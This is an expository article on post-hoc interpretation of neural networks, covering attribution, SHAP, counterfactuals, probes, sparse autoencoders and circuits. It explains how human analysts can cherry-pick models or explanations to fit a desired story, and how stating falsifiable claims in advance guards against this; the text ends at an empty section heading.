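# Post-hoc interpretation of neural networks: how explanations are fitted to a desired story, and how to make them refutable

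## What post-hoc interpretation is and why it may be impossible to refute

Post-hoc interpretation is the attempt to explain how a trained machine-learning model works when its design doesn't supply an explanation. Researchers apply it mostly to neural networks, which people can run and copy but can't understand just by reading them. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners and counted 40 distinct methods in their answers. These methods can produce many conflicting explanations of the same network, and the explanations often come without a statement of what would show them to be wrong.

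A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer uses arithmetic to combine the numbers it receives with stored numbers, called parameters, and passes the results to the next layer. These intermediate results are called activations. The last layer produces the outputs, such as a score for each kind of animal or each possible next word. Training gradually adjusts the parameters until the outputs fit a large set of examples. After training, the parameters stay fixed, but the activations still change with every input.

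Anyone who has a network's file can print every number in it, but there are millions or billions of numbers, and they have no labels.

The alternative to post-hoc interpretation is to build a model that people can read directly. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes two senses of this. A person might be able to step through the whole calculation by hand in reasonable time, or each part might have a plain meaning, as when one branch of a decision tree stands for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". As Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, "The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". A post-hoc explanation is separate from the model, so it can fail to match what the model computes.

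Readability is a matter of degree, though. Lipton points out that a linear model with thousands of inputs is no easier to understand than a compact network, and that the coefficient linking vaccination to flu risk can change sign depending on whether the model also includes indicators for old age and infancy. For large language models, there is hardly a choice at present because, as Moshkovitz and colleagues note, nobody knows how to build a readable one.

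### The main families of method

The oldest family of methods here gives each input feature a score, called an attribution, for how much it contributed to the output. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed attributions for images from the gradient, which is the derivative of the network's score for a class, such as "dog", with respect to every pixel. A saliency map shows the size of each derivative as brightness, so a small change to a bright pixel would change the score a lot. Ideally, the bright pixels fall on the dog. The map holds only for that exact image, and Lipton warns that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map.

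LIME computes its scores from the network's inputs and outputs alone. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, cut an image into patches, grey out random subsets of them, and record what the network predicts for each altered copy. They then fit a simple linear model to those predictions, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. The patches with the largest coefficients are the explanation. To test LIME on people, they deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier labelled a husky in snow as a wolf, and LIME highlighted the snow. Of 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, 10 trusted the classifier before they saw the explanations and 3 did afterwards.

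SHAP divides a prediction among the features the way game theory divides winnings among the members of a team. Let $v(S)$ be the prediction one would expect knowing only the features in the set $S$. Adding feature $i$ changes that expectation by $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$. The SHAP value of $i$ is a weighted average of this change over every set $S$ of other features, with $F$ standing for the full set:

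$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the share of all possible orderings of the features in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. So if the features are added one at a time, $\phi_i$ is the change in the prediction when $i$ is added, averaged over all orderings.

Two features can be added in only two orders, and *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) writes out this case in full. Suppose a lender's model gives the average applicant a 40% chance of approval. For one applicant, the expected chance is 60% if we know only her income, 50% if we know only her debts, and 90% if we know both. Income adds 20 points if it is added first and 40 if it is added second, so its SHAP value is the average, 30. Debts add 10 or 30, so their SHAP value is 20. Together the two values account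 for the 50-point rise from 40% to 90%. Lundberg and Lee proved that, once $v$ is fixed, SHAP values are the only additive scores that meet three conditions: the scores add up to the prediction, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes to rely on it more.

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for a decision to change. In an example from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 but would have granted it if they earned £45,000. Ideally, the explanation gives the smallest change that would alter the decision. Which change is smallest depends on how one weighs a thousand pounds of income against, say, another year in the same job, and Wachter and colleagues accept that many counterfactuals are true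 of a single decision.

The other families examine the network's activations. A probe is a small model trained to predict some property from them. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the standard kind, a linear classifier attached to one layer. *LPASS* (2025), a study of language models that look for security flaws in software, gives the example of predicting how many lines a piece of code has. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in that layer, but the network may not use it.

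An analyst using a probe has to name the property beforehand, but with a sparse autoencoder the naming comes later. This second network represents each set of activations as a few active features out of a very large number, then reconstructs the activations from them. People look at the inputs on which a feature is most active and give it a label. In Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, the company's researchers found a feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in pictures and in English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek text. When they increased the feature's activation, the model's answers began to dwell on the bridge. That is decent evidence that the feature affects the model's answers. The label is less well supported because, according to *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, most of the time the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge.

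A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections said to produce one behaviour. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes a sentence that begins with Mary and John going to a shop and breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The model usually favours "Mary", the correct answer. Finding the names, discarding any that occurs twice and outputting the one left is enough to produce this answer. Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads, components that carry information from one position in the sentence to another. One group of heads marks the second "John" as a repeat, another steers attention away from that name, and a third copies the remaining name to the output.

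They found the heads by intervening on the model: they ran it on one sentence, replaced selected activations with those from a sentence containing three unrelated names, and measured how far the preference for "Mary" fell. They also disabled everything outside the circuit to test whether the circuit could perform the task alone. The circuit performed most of the task but failed the hardest of their tests. Some heads were backups that copy the name only when the usual heads are disabled.

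The last kind of explanation is written in ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to turn activations into a paragraph of text and a second copy to turn the paragraph back into activations. The pair scores well when the rebuilt activations resemble the originals. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 finishes the couplet with "rabbit", and the paragraph made from its activations at the end of the first line already mentions a rabbit. The researchers edited the paragraph to be about a mouse, converted the original and edited paragraphs back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. This worked about half the time, and the most common new endings were "mouse" and "house".

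One of these paragraphs also contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. The training does not directly reward paragraphs for being true or even readable.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. Plausibility is the degree to which it looks convincing to people, whether or not it is faithful. In the wolf experiment, a map that highlighted the animal's ears and muzzle would have been very plausible but unfaithful. The map that highlighted the snow was faithful, and it revealed a flaw in the classifier.

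Faithfulness concerns only the model. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, distinguish it from reliability, which is whether the model's predictions match what happens in the world. They add that even a faithful explanation of a reliable model does not establish that the world works the way the model does.

People can judge plausibility at a glance, but testing faithfulness takes an experiment. In a small survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 44.1% of respondents checked their explanations against expert knowledge, while 23.5% either did not evaluate faithfulness or assumed it. But comparison with expert knowledge mostly measures plausibility. An explanation that repeats what the expert already believes will pass, whatever the network does. The comparison also makes a faithful explanation look like a mistake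 when the network does something strange, which is when people most need an explanation.

### Three faults that go by one name

Critics often call post-hoc explanations unfalsifiable. The term comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* that a statement is about reality only in so far as it is falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) opens its critique of the field with this passage. When applied to explanations of networks, "unfalsifiable" can mean any of three faults, which need different remedies.

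Some claims are too vague to refute. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a pixel with a large gradient as one the network is "looking at". Although the gradient is a definite number, "looking at" has no definite meaning. Suppose the gradient is large on a dog's face, but blanking out the face leaves the score for "dog" unchanged. A defender can reply that the network was looking at the face without needing it, which leaves no result that would count against the claim.

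Other claims could be refuted, but nobody has tested them. For example, "Without these 26 heads the model will stop preferring Mary" is clear and easy to check. An analyst who publishes the list of heads but skips the experiment has made a falsifiable claim and given no reason to believe it. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite a review in which one in three papers relied only on anecdotal evidence. Some claims are also hard to test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that anyone can catch details its method invents about the prompt by rereading the prompt, but that invented details about the model's internal reasoning are harder to check.

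Other claims fail a test and are then rescued. Suppose an analyst predicts that knocking out certain heads will halve the model's preference for the right name, but the preference drops by only 10%. The analyst had replaced each head's output with its average value. Replacing it with zero instead gives a drop of 60%, and the analyst reports that figure in the paper. The claim is precise and an experiment supports it, but no result could have refuted it, because the analyst would have kept changing the settings. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) recommends setting numerical thresholds before the analysis, so that a claim that misses its threshold cannot be "silently re-scoped to a weaker form". Popper saw that logic alone cannot prevent such rescues, and asked scientists to adopt a rule against them.

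A careful reader can spot vague wording, and can notice that an experiment is missing. A rescue leaves no trace in the finished paper.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) finds that causal and mechanistic work, such as the study of circuits, more often states hypotheses that could fail than work based on heatmaps and visualisations. That seems right, since Wang and colleagues could report that their circuit fell short only because they had defined what would count as falling short. But a claim that could fail helps little if the method behind it gives a plausible explanation of any network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects published cases in which attribution, probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit discovery all gave plausible-looking explanations of random networks, which had learned nothing.

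### Working backwards from a conclusion

Lipton warned in 2016 that when people develop post-hoc methods to satisfy subjective demands, they might "deliberately or not" optimise them to present misleading but plausible explanations. He compared this to employers and universities crediting their choices to virtues like "leadership" or "originality" when those choices disguised racial or gender discrimination. In the later journal version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, he added a question about LIME: without a rigorously defined objective, "who is to say which hyperparameters are correct?" Hyperparameters are the settings that the analyst has to choose.

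Every family has some.

| Method | Settings the analyst picks |
|---|---|
| Gradient attribution | which score to differentiate; how to merge colour channels; whether to smooth the map |
| LIME | how to cut up the input; how fast weight falls with distance; how many patches to show |
| SHAP | how to fill in the features outside $S$; which data to average over |
| Counterfactuals | how to measure the size of a change; which features may change |
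| Probes | which layer; how large a probe; which examples to train it on |
| Sparse autoencoders | how many features; how few may be active; which examples to label from |
| Circuits | what to put in place of a knocked-out part; which sentences to use; where to draw the boundary |
| Ordinary language | which layer and word to read; which of several generated texts to quote |

A user who tries only five rates of fall-off, four numbers of patches and three ways of cutting up the image can get sixty LIME explanations of one prediction. Moshkovitz and colleagues complain that methods come with such parameters but no account of what they mean for the explanation, and 26.5% of their respondents found it unclear how to choose them.

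In the honest order of work, the analyst settles the question and the settings, runs the method, and reports what comes out. Working backwards reverses this. The analyst starts from the conclusion, tries settings until one of them yields it, and reports that one as though it had been the only candidate. (The same trick works one level up, by choosing among equally accurate models for the sake of their explanations.)

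A small change in how SHAP is defined can change its explanation of a prediction, despite its uniqueness theorem. Imagine a lender's model that receives both postcode and ethnicity but uses only postcode, in a town where each ethnic group lives in its own postcode. The average applicant has a 40% chance of approval. One applicant's postcode lowers hers to 20%, so SHAP has to divide a loss of 20 points between the two features. Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the expected prediction given the known features. Under that definition, postcode and ethnicity score minus 10 each, because either one reveals the other. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) uses what it calls the most common version, which averages over the unknown features as if they were unrelated to the known ones. Under that version, postcode scores minus 20 and ethnicity scores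 zero.

Both calculations are correct, and both are called SHAP. One measures what we learn about the prediction from a feature, and the other measures whether the formula uses that feature. A lender facing a lawsuit will prefer the zero, and the plaintiffs will prefer the minus 10. Either side could defend its choice of calculation if it had chosen before seeing the numbers.

An explanation can be fitted to a desired story without bad faith. Simonyan and colleagues also generated artificial images to show what a network had learned about a class, by searching for the image with the highest class score. They had a sound reason to use the raw score instead of the probability, which also rises when the scores of rival classes fall. They tried the probability anyway, reported that the results "were not visually prominent", and took this as confirming their intuition. They reported this openly,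 and their reason holds without the pictures. But they checked whether the pictures looked good, which is a test of plausibility. An analyst who applies that test to dozens of settings and mentions only the one that passed will end up with a convincing explanation of almost any network.

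## How an explanation is fitted to a desired story

An analyst who wants an explanation that supports a chosen conclusion can train many models that predict about equally well and search among them, or can search among explanations of a single model by varying the method or its settings. Researchers have measured how much the explanations vary in each case, mostly on tabular data about borrowers, defendants and patients, where a model can be trained in seconds. They often vary widely, but for some explanations, hours of searching found no alternative.

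### Choosing the model

This problem is closely related to p-hacking in statistics, which means running many analyses and reporting only the statistically significant results. Suppose a researcher runs twenty independent tests for effects that don't exist, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance of at least one false positive is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. A reader who sees only a positive result will mistake it for a discovery.

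*X-Hacking* (Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to explanations. The X comes from XAI, short for "explainable AI". An analyst who X-hacks searches through models until one yields the wanted explanation, then deceives readers by presenting that model as the product of ordinary work and leaving out all the others. The final analysis may contain no errors. A reviewer could approve each choice in it, and another analyst might have made the same choices innocently.

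X-hacking depends on the Rashomon set, the set of models that perform about equally well on a task. The name comes from a Japanese film in which people give contradictory accounts of a samurai's death. Sharma and colleagues define the set with a baseline model whose accuracy is $b$. Any model $m$ that does at least as well belongs to it:

$$R = \{m : \text{accuracy}(m) \ge b\}$$

Now let $x^*$ be the feature that matters most to the baseline model, and suppose the analyst would like to say that it hardly matters. The models that support this story are those that rank $x^*$ below third place:

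$$C = \{m : \text{rank}_m(x^*) > 3\}$$

The analyst can report any model in the overlap, $R \cap C$. If the overlap is empty, nobody can tell the story without giving up some accuracy.

Sharma and colleagues tested how often the overlap is empty on 23 public datasets with a yes-or-no outcome. Their baseline was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, with default settings. They then ran AutoML software, which automatically tries many kinds of model and setting, for an hour on each dataset. They kept the models that beat the baseline and ranked each model's features by the average size of their SHAP values. For about a third of the datasets, none of the better models pushed the baseline's top feature out of the top three, while for a similar share, almost all of them did. On a heart disease dataset, an analyst could even choose the direction of an effect, because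 some of the better models linked greater height to less disease, while the baseline and others showed the opposite or no clear trend.

On the datasets where almost every better model demoted the baseline's top feature, an analyst who reported the baseline's explanation would be giving the less typical account. The baseline was also easy to beat. If the analyst had to come within a fraction of a percent of the best model anyone could find, the Rashomon set would shrink, and the overlap probably would too.

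In that experiment the software searched only for accuracy, and the researchers checked the explanations afterwards. They also ran a search that rewarded both accuracy and a low SHAP value for the chosen feature. For 15 of the 23 datasets, it found a model within an hour that beat the baseline and moved the top feature out of the top three. These searches took between 3 seconds and 55 minutes, and 14 of them took less than six minutes. But when the researchers targeted the four leading features of every dataset, 92 in all, the search failed on 20 of them even after 12 hours.

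What mainly decides whether a feature resists is redundancy, that is, whether other features carry the same information. Imagine a table with two columns, $a$ and $b$, that both record a person's height $h$. Whatever number we choose for $w$, the model

$$f = w\,a + (1-w)\,b$$

makes the same prediction, $h$. In the most common version of SHAP, the score of a feature in a weighted sum like this is its weight times its distance from the average. So column $a$ scores $w(h - \bar h)$ and column $b$ scores $(1-w)(h - \bar h)$, where $\bar h$ is the average height. With $w = 1$, column $a$ gets all the credit, and with $w = 0$ it gets none. With $w = -1$, column $a$ lowers the prediction for tall people, and column $b$ makes up for it with a double score. These models are equally accurate, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one of them.

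Real features are rarely exact copies of each other. Sharma and colleagues simulated pairs of features that measured the same thing with varying amounts of noise, and found that the more information the two shared, the more freely credit could move between them. A feature with information that no other feature has keeps its credit, because a model that doesn't use it predicts worse. The researchers conclude that if all the features are independent, nobody can manipulate their SHAP values without changing the model's accuracy.

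SHAP as Lundberg and Lee defined it would prevent the trick with the two columns, because it gives each column half the credit whatever $w$ is. But it also credits a column that the model doesn't use, as in the example of postcode and ethnicity.

Redundant features are common where explanations are most contested, because protected characteristics such as sex and ethnicity tend to have proxies. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared two models on the Adult dataset, a standard set of census records used to predict who has a high income. One model, XGBoost, adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. The other, logistic regression, computes a weighted sum of the features. For 200 people about whom the models agreed, XGBoost's explanations consistently ranked marital status, relationship and occupation first, while logistic regression's ranked education,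 sex and age first. The relationship column contains values such as "husband" and "wife", so it reveals the sex of many married people. An organisation that didn't want sex to appear in its explanations could deploy XGBoost without changing any of these 200 predictions.

The same thing happened with COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Among defendants whom both models rated as high-risk, the leading factor was prior convictions under XGBoost and age under logistic regression. The difference matters to defendants, who can dispute an error in their criminal record but can't change their age.

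Thackshanaramana made 93,510 such comparisons across 24 datasets, all on cases where the models made the same prediction. In 35.4% of them, the rank correlation between the two explanations was below 0.5. (A rank correlation of 1 means two lists have the same order, and 0 means their orders are unrelated.) In a related analysis of 20 datasets, 76.8% of pairs differed on at least one of the top three features. This includes pairs that shared two of the three, so the disagreement is milder than the figure sounds. Thackshanaramana used one SHAP routine for the tree models and another for logistic regression, so the difference in routines may account for part of the disagreement.

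An analyst using neural networks may be able to get a different explanation without changing the kind of model. In a smaller comparison, 34.4% of pairs of networks fell below the 0.5 mark, compared with 10.0% of pairs of tree models and 6.7% of pairs of linear models. Thackshanaramana attributes this to how networks train, since the random starting values and the order of the examples can lead to networks that make similar predictions but rely on different features. An analyst could retrain a network with several random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices, and keep the network whose explanation best fits the desired story.

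The amount of choice also depends on the software. Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026), in *Equally Good, Yet Different*, proposed a score for it. Among the models close to the best one, find the feature that most of them place in their top $k$, and subtract the share that do so from 1:

$$\text{XHack} = 1 - \max_f \frac{\text{number of near-best models with } f \text{ in their top } k}{\text{number of near-best models}}$$

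A score of 0.6 means that the most widely shared feature is in the top $k$ in only 40% of the models. Woźnica and colleagues compared two AutoML packages, AutoGluon and H2O, on 28 datasets. With AutoGluon, the score was close to zero on most datasets when they counted only models very near the best. With H2O, it was markedly higher and varied more. Part of the gap may come from measurement, because they calculated feature importance differently for H2O's neural networks than for the other models.

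A score of zero guarantees only that all the models have the same top feature. Woźnica and colleagues therefore go too far in holding that it leaves no room to manipulate the story. A lender willing to admit that income matters could still choose whether ethnicity also appears in the explanation.

Agreement between models under one explanation method is weak evidence that they work alike. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) compares 27 near-equal models from two families on a wine-quality dataset. Under LIME, all 27 had the same top feature for every wine in the test, so the choice of model seemed not to affect the explanation. Under SHAP, the top feature differed in 10 to 12% of comparisons. LIME's linear approximation can smooth away differences between models.

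To check for X-hacking, Sharma and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who has the raw data train many acceptable models, compute the disputed quantity for each, and plot the results in an "explanation histogram". In the heart-disease example, the quantity would be the slope that relates height to its SHAP value. If the published slope lies far out in one tail, the published model is unusual, and its author should explain why they chose it. An unusual slope doesn't prove misconduct, because an honest analyst who trains a single model will land in the outermost 5% one time in twenty, and the reviewer's models may not be representative.

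Sharma and colleagues' experiments show that X-hacking is easy, but they found no case of it outside their experiments, and nobody knows how common it is.

### Choosing the explanation

Even when the model is fixed, an analyst can choose the explanation method. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. The researchers then compared six attribution methods on four datasets. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. For photographs, agreement depended on what the methods scored. LIME and SHAP scored patches of the image, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, two refinements of the gradient map, scored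 single pixels, and their correlation was 0.001.

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) finds a milder version of the same thing in models that predict whether borrowers will default. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features but ranked them differently. LIME's top feature, whether the borrower owns a home, came eleventh under SHAP. By choosing between the two methods, a bank could truthfully describe home ownership as the most important factor or leave it out of a list of the top ten.

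*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) objects that much of this disagreement is not a fault, because the methods compute different quantities. Gradients and SHAP values, for example, differ, "so it would be strange if they agreed". On this view, disagreement reveals a problem only if the two calculations were meant to measure the same thing, as when one method with the same settings gives different rankings on different runs. This is correct, but people tend to report all of these quantities as "importance", and an analyst can choose between them after seeing the numbers, as with the two versions of SHAP.

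Counterfactual explanations leave even more to choose from. In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023) ran ten counterfactual algorithms for one person whom a model had refused credit. One found no counterfactual. Of the others, one changed only the bank-account entry, another only the entry for other investments, and a third all 14 features, including sex. A single algorithm can also produce many counterfactuals. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) counted more than 100 different ones per person on a German dataset with 20 features.

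A provider who has to report one of these needs a rule for ranking them, and can choose the rule last. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, work through an invented example. A 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000 applies for a loan, and the model refuses her. The provider finds five altered versions of her application that the model would accept:

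| Version | Income | Gender | Job | Age | Features changed | Normalised distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | €28,000 | male | temporary | 30 | 2 | 1.044 |
| e2 | €30,000 | female | permanent | 35 | 3 | 1.500 |
| e3 | €26,000 | female | permanent | 31 | 3 | 1.025 |
| e4 | €35,000 | male | temporary | 32 | 3 | 1.470 |
| e5 | €30,000 | male | permanent | 35 | 4 | 1.803 |

One reasonable rule is to report the version that changes the fewest features, which is e1. The provider would then have to tell the applicant that she would have got the loan if she had been a man earning €3,000 more, which it would prefer to avoid.

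Another reasonable rule is to report the version closest to the original application. To add up euros and years, the provider rescales each feature so that its lowest value in the example becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. Incomes run from €25,000 to €35,000, so a rise of €3,000 counts as 0.3. Ages run from 30 to 35, so one year counts as 0.2. A change of gender or of job type counts as 1. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squares:

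$$d(e_1) = \sqrt{0.3^2 + 1^2} = 1.044 \qquad d(e_3) = \sqrt{0.1^2 + 1^2 + 0.2^2} = 1.025$$

Now e3 is the closest of the five by a small margin, as anyone who checks the arithmetic can confirm. The applicant is told, correctly, that she would have got the loan with a permanent job, another €1,000 and another year of age.

The margin is so thin that changing the list of candidates can change the winner, just as changing the rule can. If the provider had never generated e2 and e5, the ages would run only from 30 to 32, and a difference of one year would count as 0.5. The distance of e3 would rise to 1.12, and e1 would win again. Including e2 and e5 therefore changes which letter the applicant gets, even though neither comes first under either rule.

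### What an auditor can detect

Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked if a better one was available, as judged by a ranking rule chosen independently of the result. An auditor can see only what the provider discloses, not what it intended, so the researchers asked what an auditor could learn from different amounts of disclosure.

In the first test, an auditor had full access to the model, the program that generates counterfactuals, the ranking rule, the code and the random seeds. The test used the Adult dataset, with ten counterfactuals generated for each person. A hypothetical provider secretly avoided any counterfactual that changed sex, relationship or marital status. When the provider claimed to report the closest counterfactual, the auditor caught him, because a closer one existed for some people. When he claimed to report the one with the fewest changes, the auditor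 checked ten people and found no discrepancy, although there were 8 among the first 100 people.

A rule that only counts changes produces many ties, and a provider can choose among tied explanations without breaking it. An auditor may also sample too few cases. If 8 cases in 100 are suspect, ten drawn at random will include none of them about four times in ten. Even an auditor who finds no discrepancy has confirmed only that the explanations fit the stated rule. The provider may have tried other rules, programs and seeds before choosing the ones in the file.

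Often the auditor gets less, perhaps the code without the seeds. Poor explanation quality is then an unreliable sign of cherry-picking, even though a provider who avoids certain features might be expected to settle for worse counterfactuals. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair used the same seeds, but one could change any feature and the other could not change the sensitive ones. In 25 of the pairs, the restricted run did better, changing fewer features on average. This can happen because the program stops at the first counterfactual that works, so restricting it may prevent needless changes. Changing the seed alone affected the quality scores at least as much as cherry-picking did.

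The rejected applicant usually has only the letter. Hinns and colleagues prove that selection is undetectable if the provider could have used any model, any method and any ranking, because every explanation is then possible and nobody can rule out that a better one existed. This is close to true by definition, but it describes the position of someone who knows nothing about how the provider produced the letter.

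Even a modest commitment from the provider makes its explanations easier to check. Suppose a bank says that it uses a linear model, which adds up weighted features, and applicants pool their letters. The letters imply that the bank approves men with incomes below €50,000 and women with incomes above it, and refuses everyone else. No linear model on income and gender can produce this pattern, so either the letters or the bank's description of its model must be wrong. In general, one better alternative is enough to expose cherry-picking, but ruling out cherry-picking requires checking every alternative. Hinns and colleagues therefore trust detection less than fixing the procedure and the seeds beforehand.

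### When the provider and the recipient want different things

Bordt and colleagues distinguish two settings in which people ask for explanations. In a cooperative setting, such as engineers debugging their own model, everyone wants the most informative explanation, and it helps to have several to compare. In an adversarial setting, the provider and the recipient of the explanation have opposed interests. A bank that has refused a loan wants an explanation that the customer can't contest, while the customer wants to know whether there are grounds to contest the refusal. Goethals and colleagues list three motives for a provider to favor one explanation over another: avoiding liability, promoting its own beliefs, and increasing profit.

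Bordt and colleagues argue that a provider who wants a particular explanation can get it without tampering, through the ordinary choices involved in building and explaining a model: the model, the explanation method, its settings, and the reference data with which some methods compare an applicant. For example, if a lender uses the common version of SHAP to compare a woman only with other women, her gender will get a score of zero, because gender doesn't vary in the comparison. If the lender compares her with all applicants, gender may get a large score for the same model.

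(People can also build models that discriminate while their explanations look harmless, but the providers described here have no need to.)

Bordt and colleagues propose that examiners stop auditing explanations. Even to check whether an explanation has anything to do with the model, an examiner must be able to submit applications and see the decisions, and if she can do that, she might as well test the decisions directly. In the loan example, she could submit two applications with an income of €28,000, a temporary job and an age of 30, identical except for gender. If the provider's list of five contains every version with so few changes, the model will approve the man and refuse the woman, and the provider cannot hide this by choosing a different ranking rule.

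This argument is persuasive for a question like discrimination, which concerns the decisions themselves. Bordt and colleagues accordingly limit it to explanations of single decisions about people in adversarial settings. The argument doesn't help a researcher who wants to know how a network arrives at an answer, since networks that work differently inside can give the same answers.

### How it happens without intent

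People can fit an explanation to a story without noticing, so it can happen even in a cooperative setting. In *The garden of forking paths* (2013), the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken explain how this happens in data analysis. Even without trying several analyses, as p-hackers do, a researcher can have the same problem if different data would have led to a different choice of analysis.

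Explaining a model involves many such choices. Suppose a hospital's model predicts which patients will deteriorate, and the first SHAP plot ranks day of admission as the most important feature. The analyst suspects a mistake and finds that the reference data included only weekdays. With better reference data, blood pressure ranks first, and the analyst reports that result. Every step is good practice, but if blood pressure had ranked first at the start, nobody would have checked the reference data. When analysts recheck only the explanations that surprise them, the published explanations are skewed toward what they expected.

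Krishna and colleagues saw something similar when they gave 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. About a third of the reasons given (32%) were that one explanation fitted the participant's intuition better. Another third concerned the general merits of a method, such as its theory or how recently it was published. Fourteen participants said they met such conflicts in their own work. Of these, seven had personal rules of thumb for choosing, five had no way of deciding, and two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful. These are small numbers, but many participants chose the explanation that looked right to them even though they had nothing to gain from either one.

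*When Explanations Deceive* (Tekkesinoglu, 2026) describes a grey area between honest error and fraud, where people know a method's limitations and ignore them, or exploit them when it suits. A team might know that its SHAP values depend heavily on the reference data, get a result that pleases the client, and therefore not try any other reference data. An auditor would find it hard to tell this team from one that chose the same data in good faith.

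For someone judging the explanation, the analyst's motive matters less than how many alternatives the analyst tried or would have tried. A fraudulent search through 500 models can produce the same plot as an innocent series of corrections. If the analyst releases the code and seeds, others can reproduce that plot, but they can't see what the analyst discarded.

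## Stating a claim that could turn out false

An analyst who writes a claim down before running the method can no longer shape the claim to suit the result. This helps only if some possible result would contradict the claim. Popper (1962), in *Conjectures and Refutations*, illustrated this by comparing the psychological theories of Sigmund Freud and Alfred Adler with Einstein's theory of gravitation. Followers of Freud and Adler could explain why one man pushes a child into the water to drown it, and just as easily why another dies trying to save the child. Popper could think of no behaviour that either theory ruled out. Einstein's theory predicted that stars close to the sun would appear slightly out of place during an eclipse, and astronomers who found them in their usual places would have refuted it. Popper concluded that a theory is better the more it rules out.

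### One hypothesis in four versions

Leavitt and Morcos show how to state a claim about a neural network so that more possible results would prove it false. Their example concerns neurons, the individual units in a layer. A neuron is feature-selective if it responds much more strongly to one feature, such as curves, than to others.

No result could refute the claim "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN [deep neural network] function", because nobody can say what a network would look like if these neurons were not its "foundation".

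The second version predicts that if feature selectivity is important, researchers should find feature-selective neurons. Finding none would refute it. But a search is very unlikely to find none, since some neurons in a large network will respond more to curves than to other things by chance, and the hypothesis doesn't predict how many there should be. Finding them also wouldn't show that the network uses them.

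The third version is a causal claim and specifies an experiment to test it. If the network needs feature-selective neurons to reach its best accuracy on new examples, ablating them (switching them off) should lower that accuracy. The claim is false if accuracy doesn't drop. A drop would still leave some doubt, because switching off any neuron, selective or not, might lower accuracy.

The strongest version of the claim predicts how much damage each ablation will do and is tested against a rival hypothesis. Ablating a curve-selective neuron should make the network worse at recognising round objects, in proportion to how selective the neuron is. If ablating weakly selective neurons does as much damage as ablating strongly selective ones, the claim fails. The rival hypothesis is that the network represents curves by a combination of many neurons, so ablating the combination should do more damage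 than ablating single neurons.

Leavitt and Morcos hold that this version separates what is necessary from what is sufficient, but both experiments remove something, so they test only what is necessary. (Elsewhere in the paper they make the same point about ablating single neurons.) "In proportion" is also loose, since an analyst could call a slight upward tilt in a cloud of points a success. A numerical threshold, such as a correlation of at least 0.5 between selectivity and damage, would fix this. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* credits three of its project's most useful results to such thresholds. One was that attribution patching, a quick way to estimate the effect of replacing an activation, tended to give low estimates near the end of training where the measured effects were high.

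### How researchers tested selectivity

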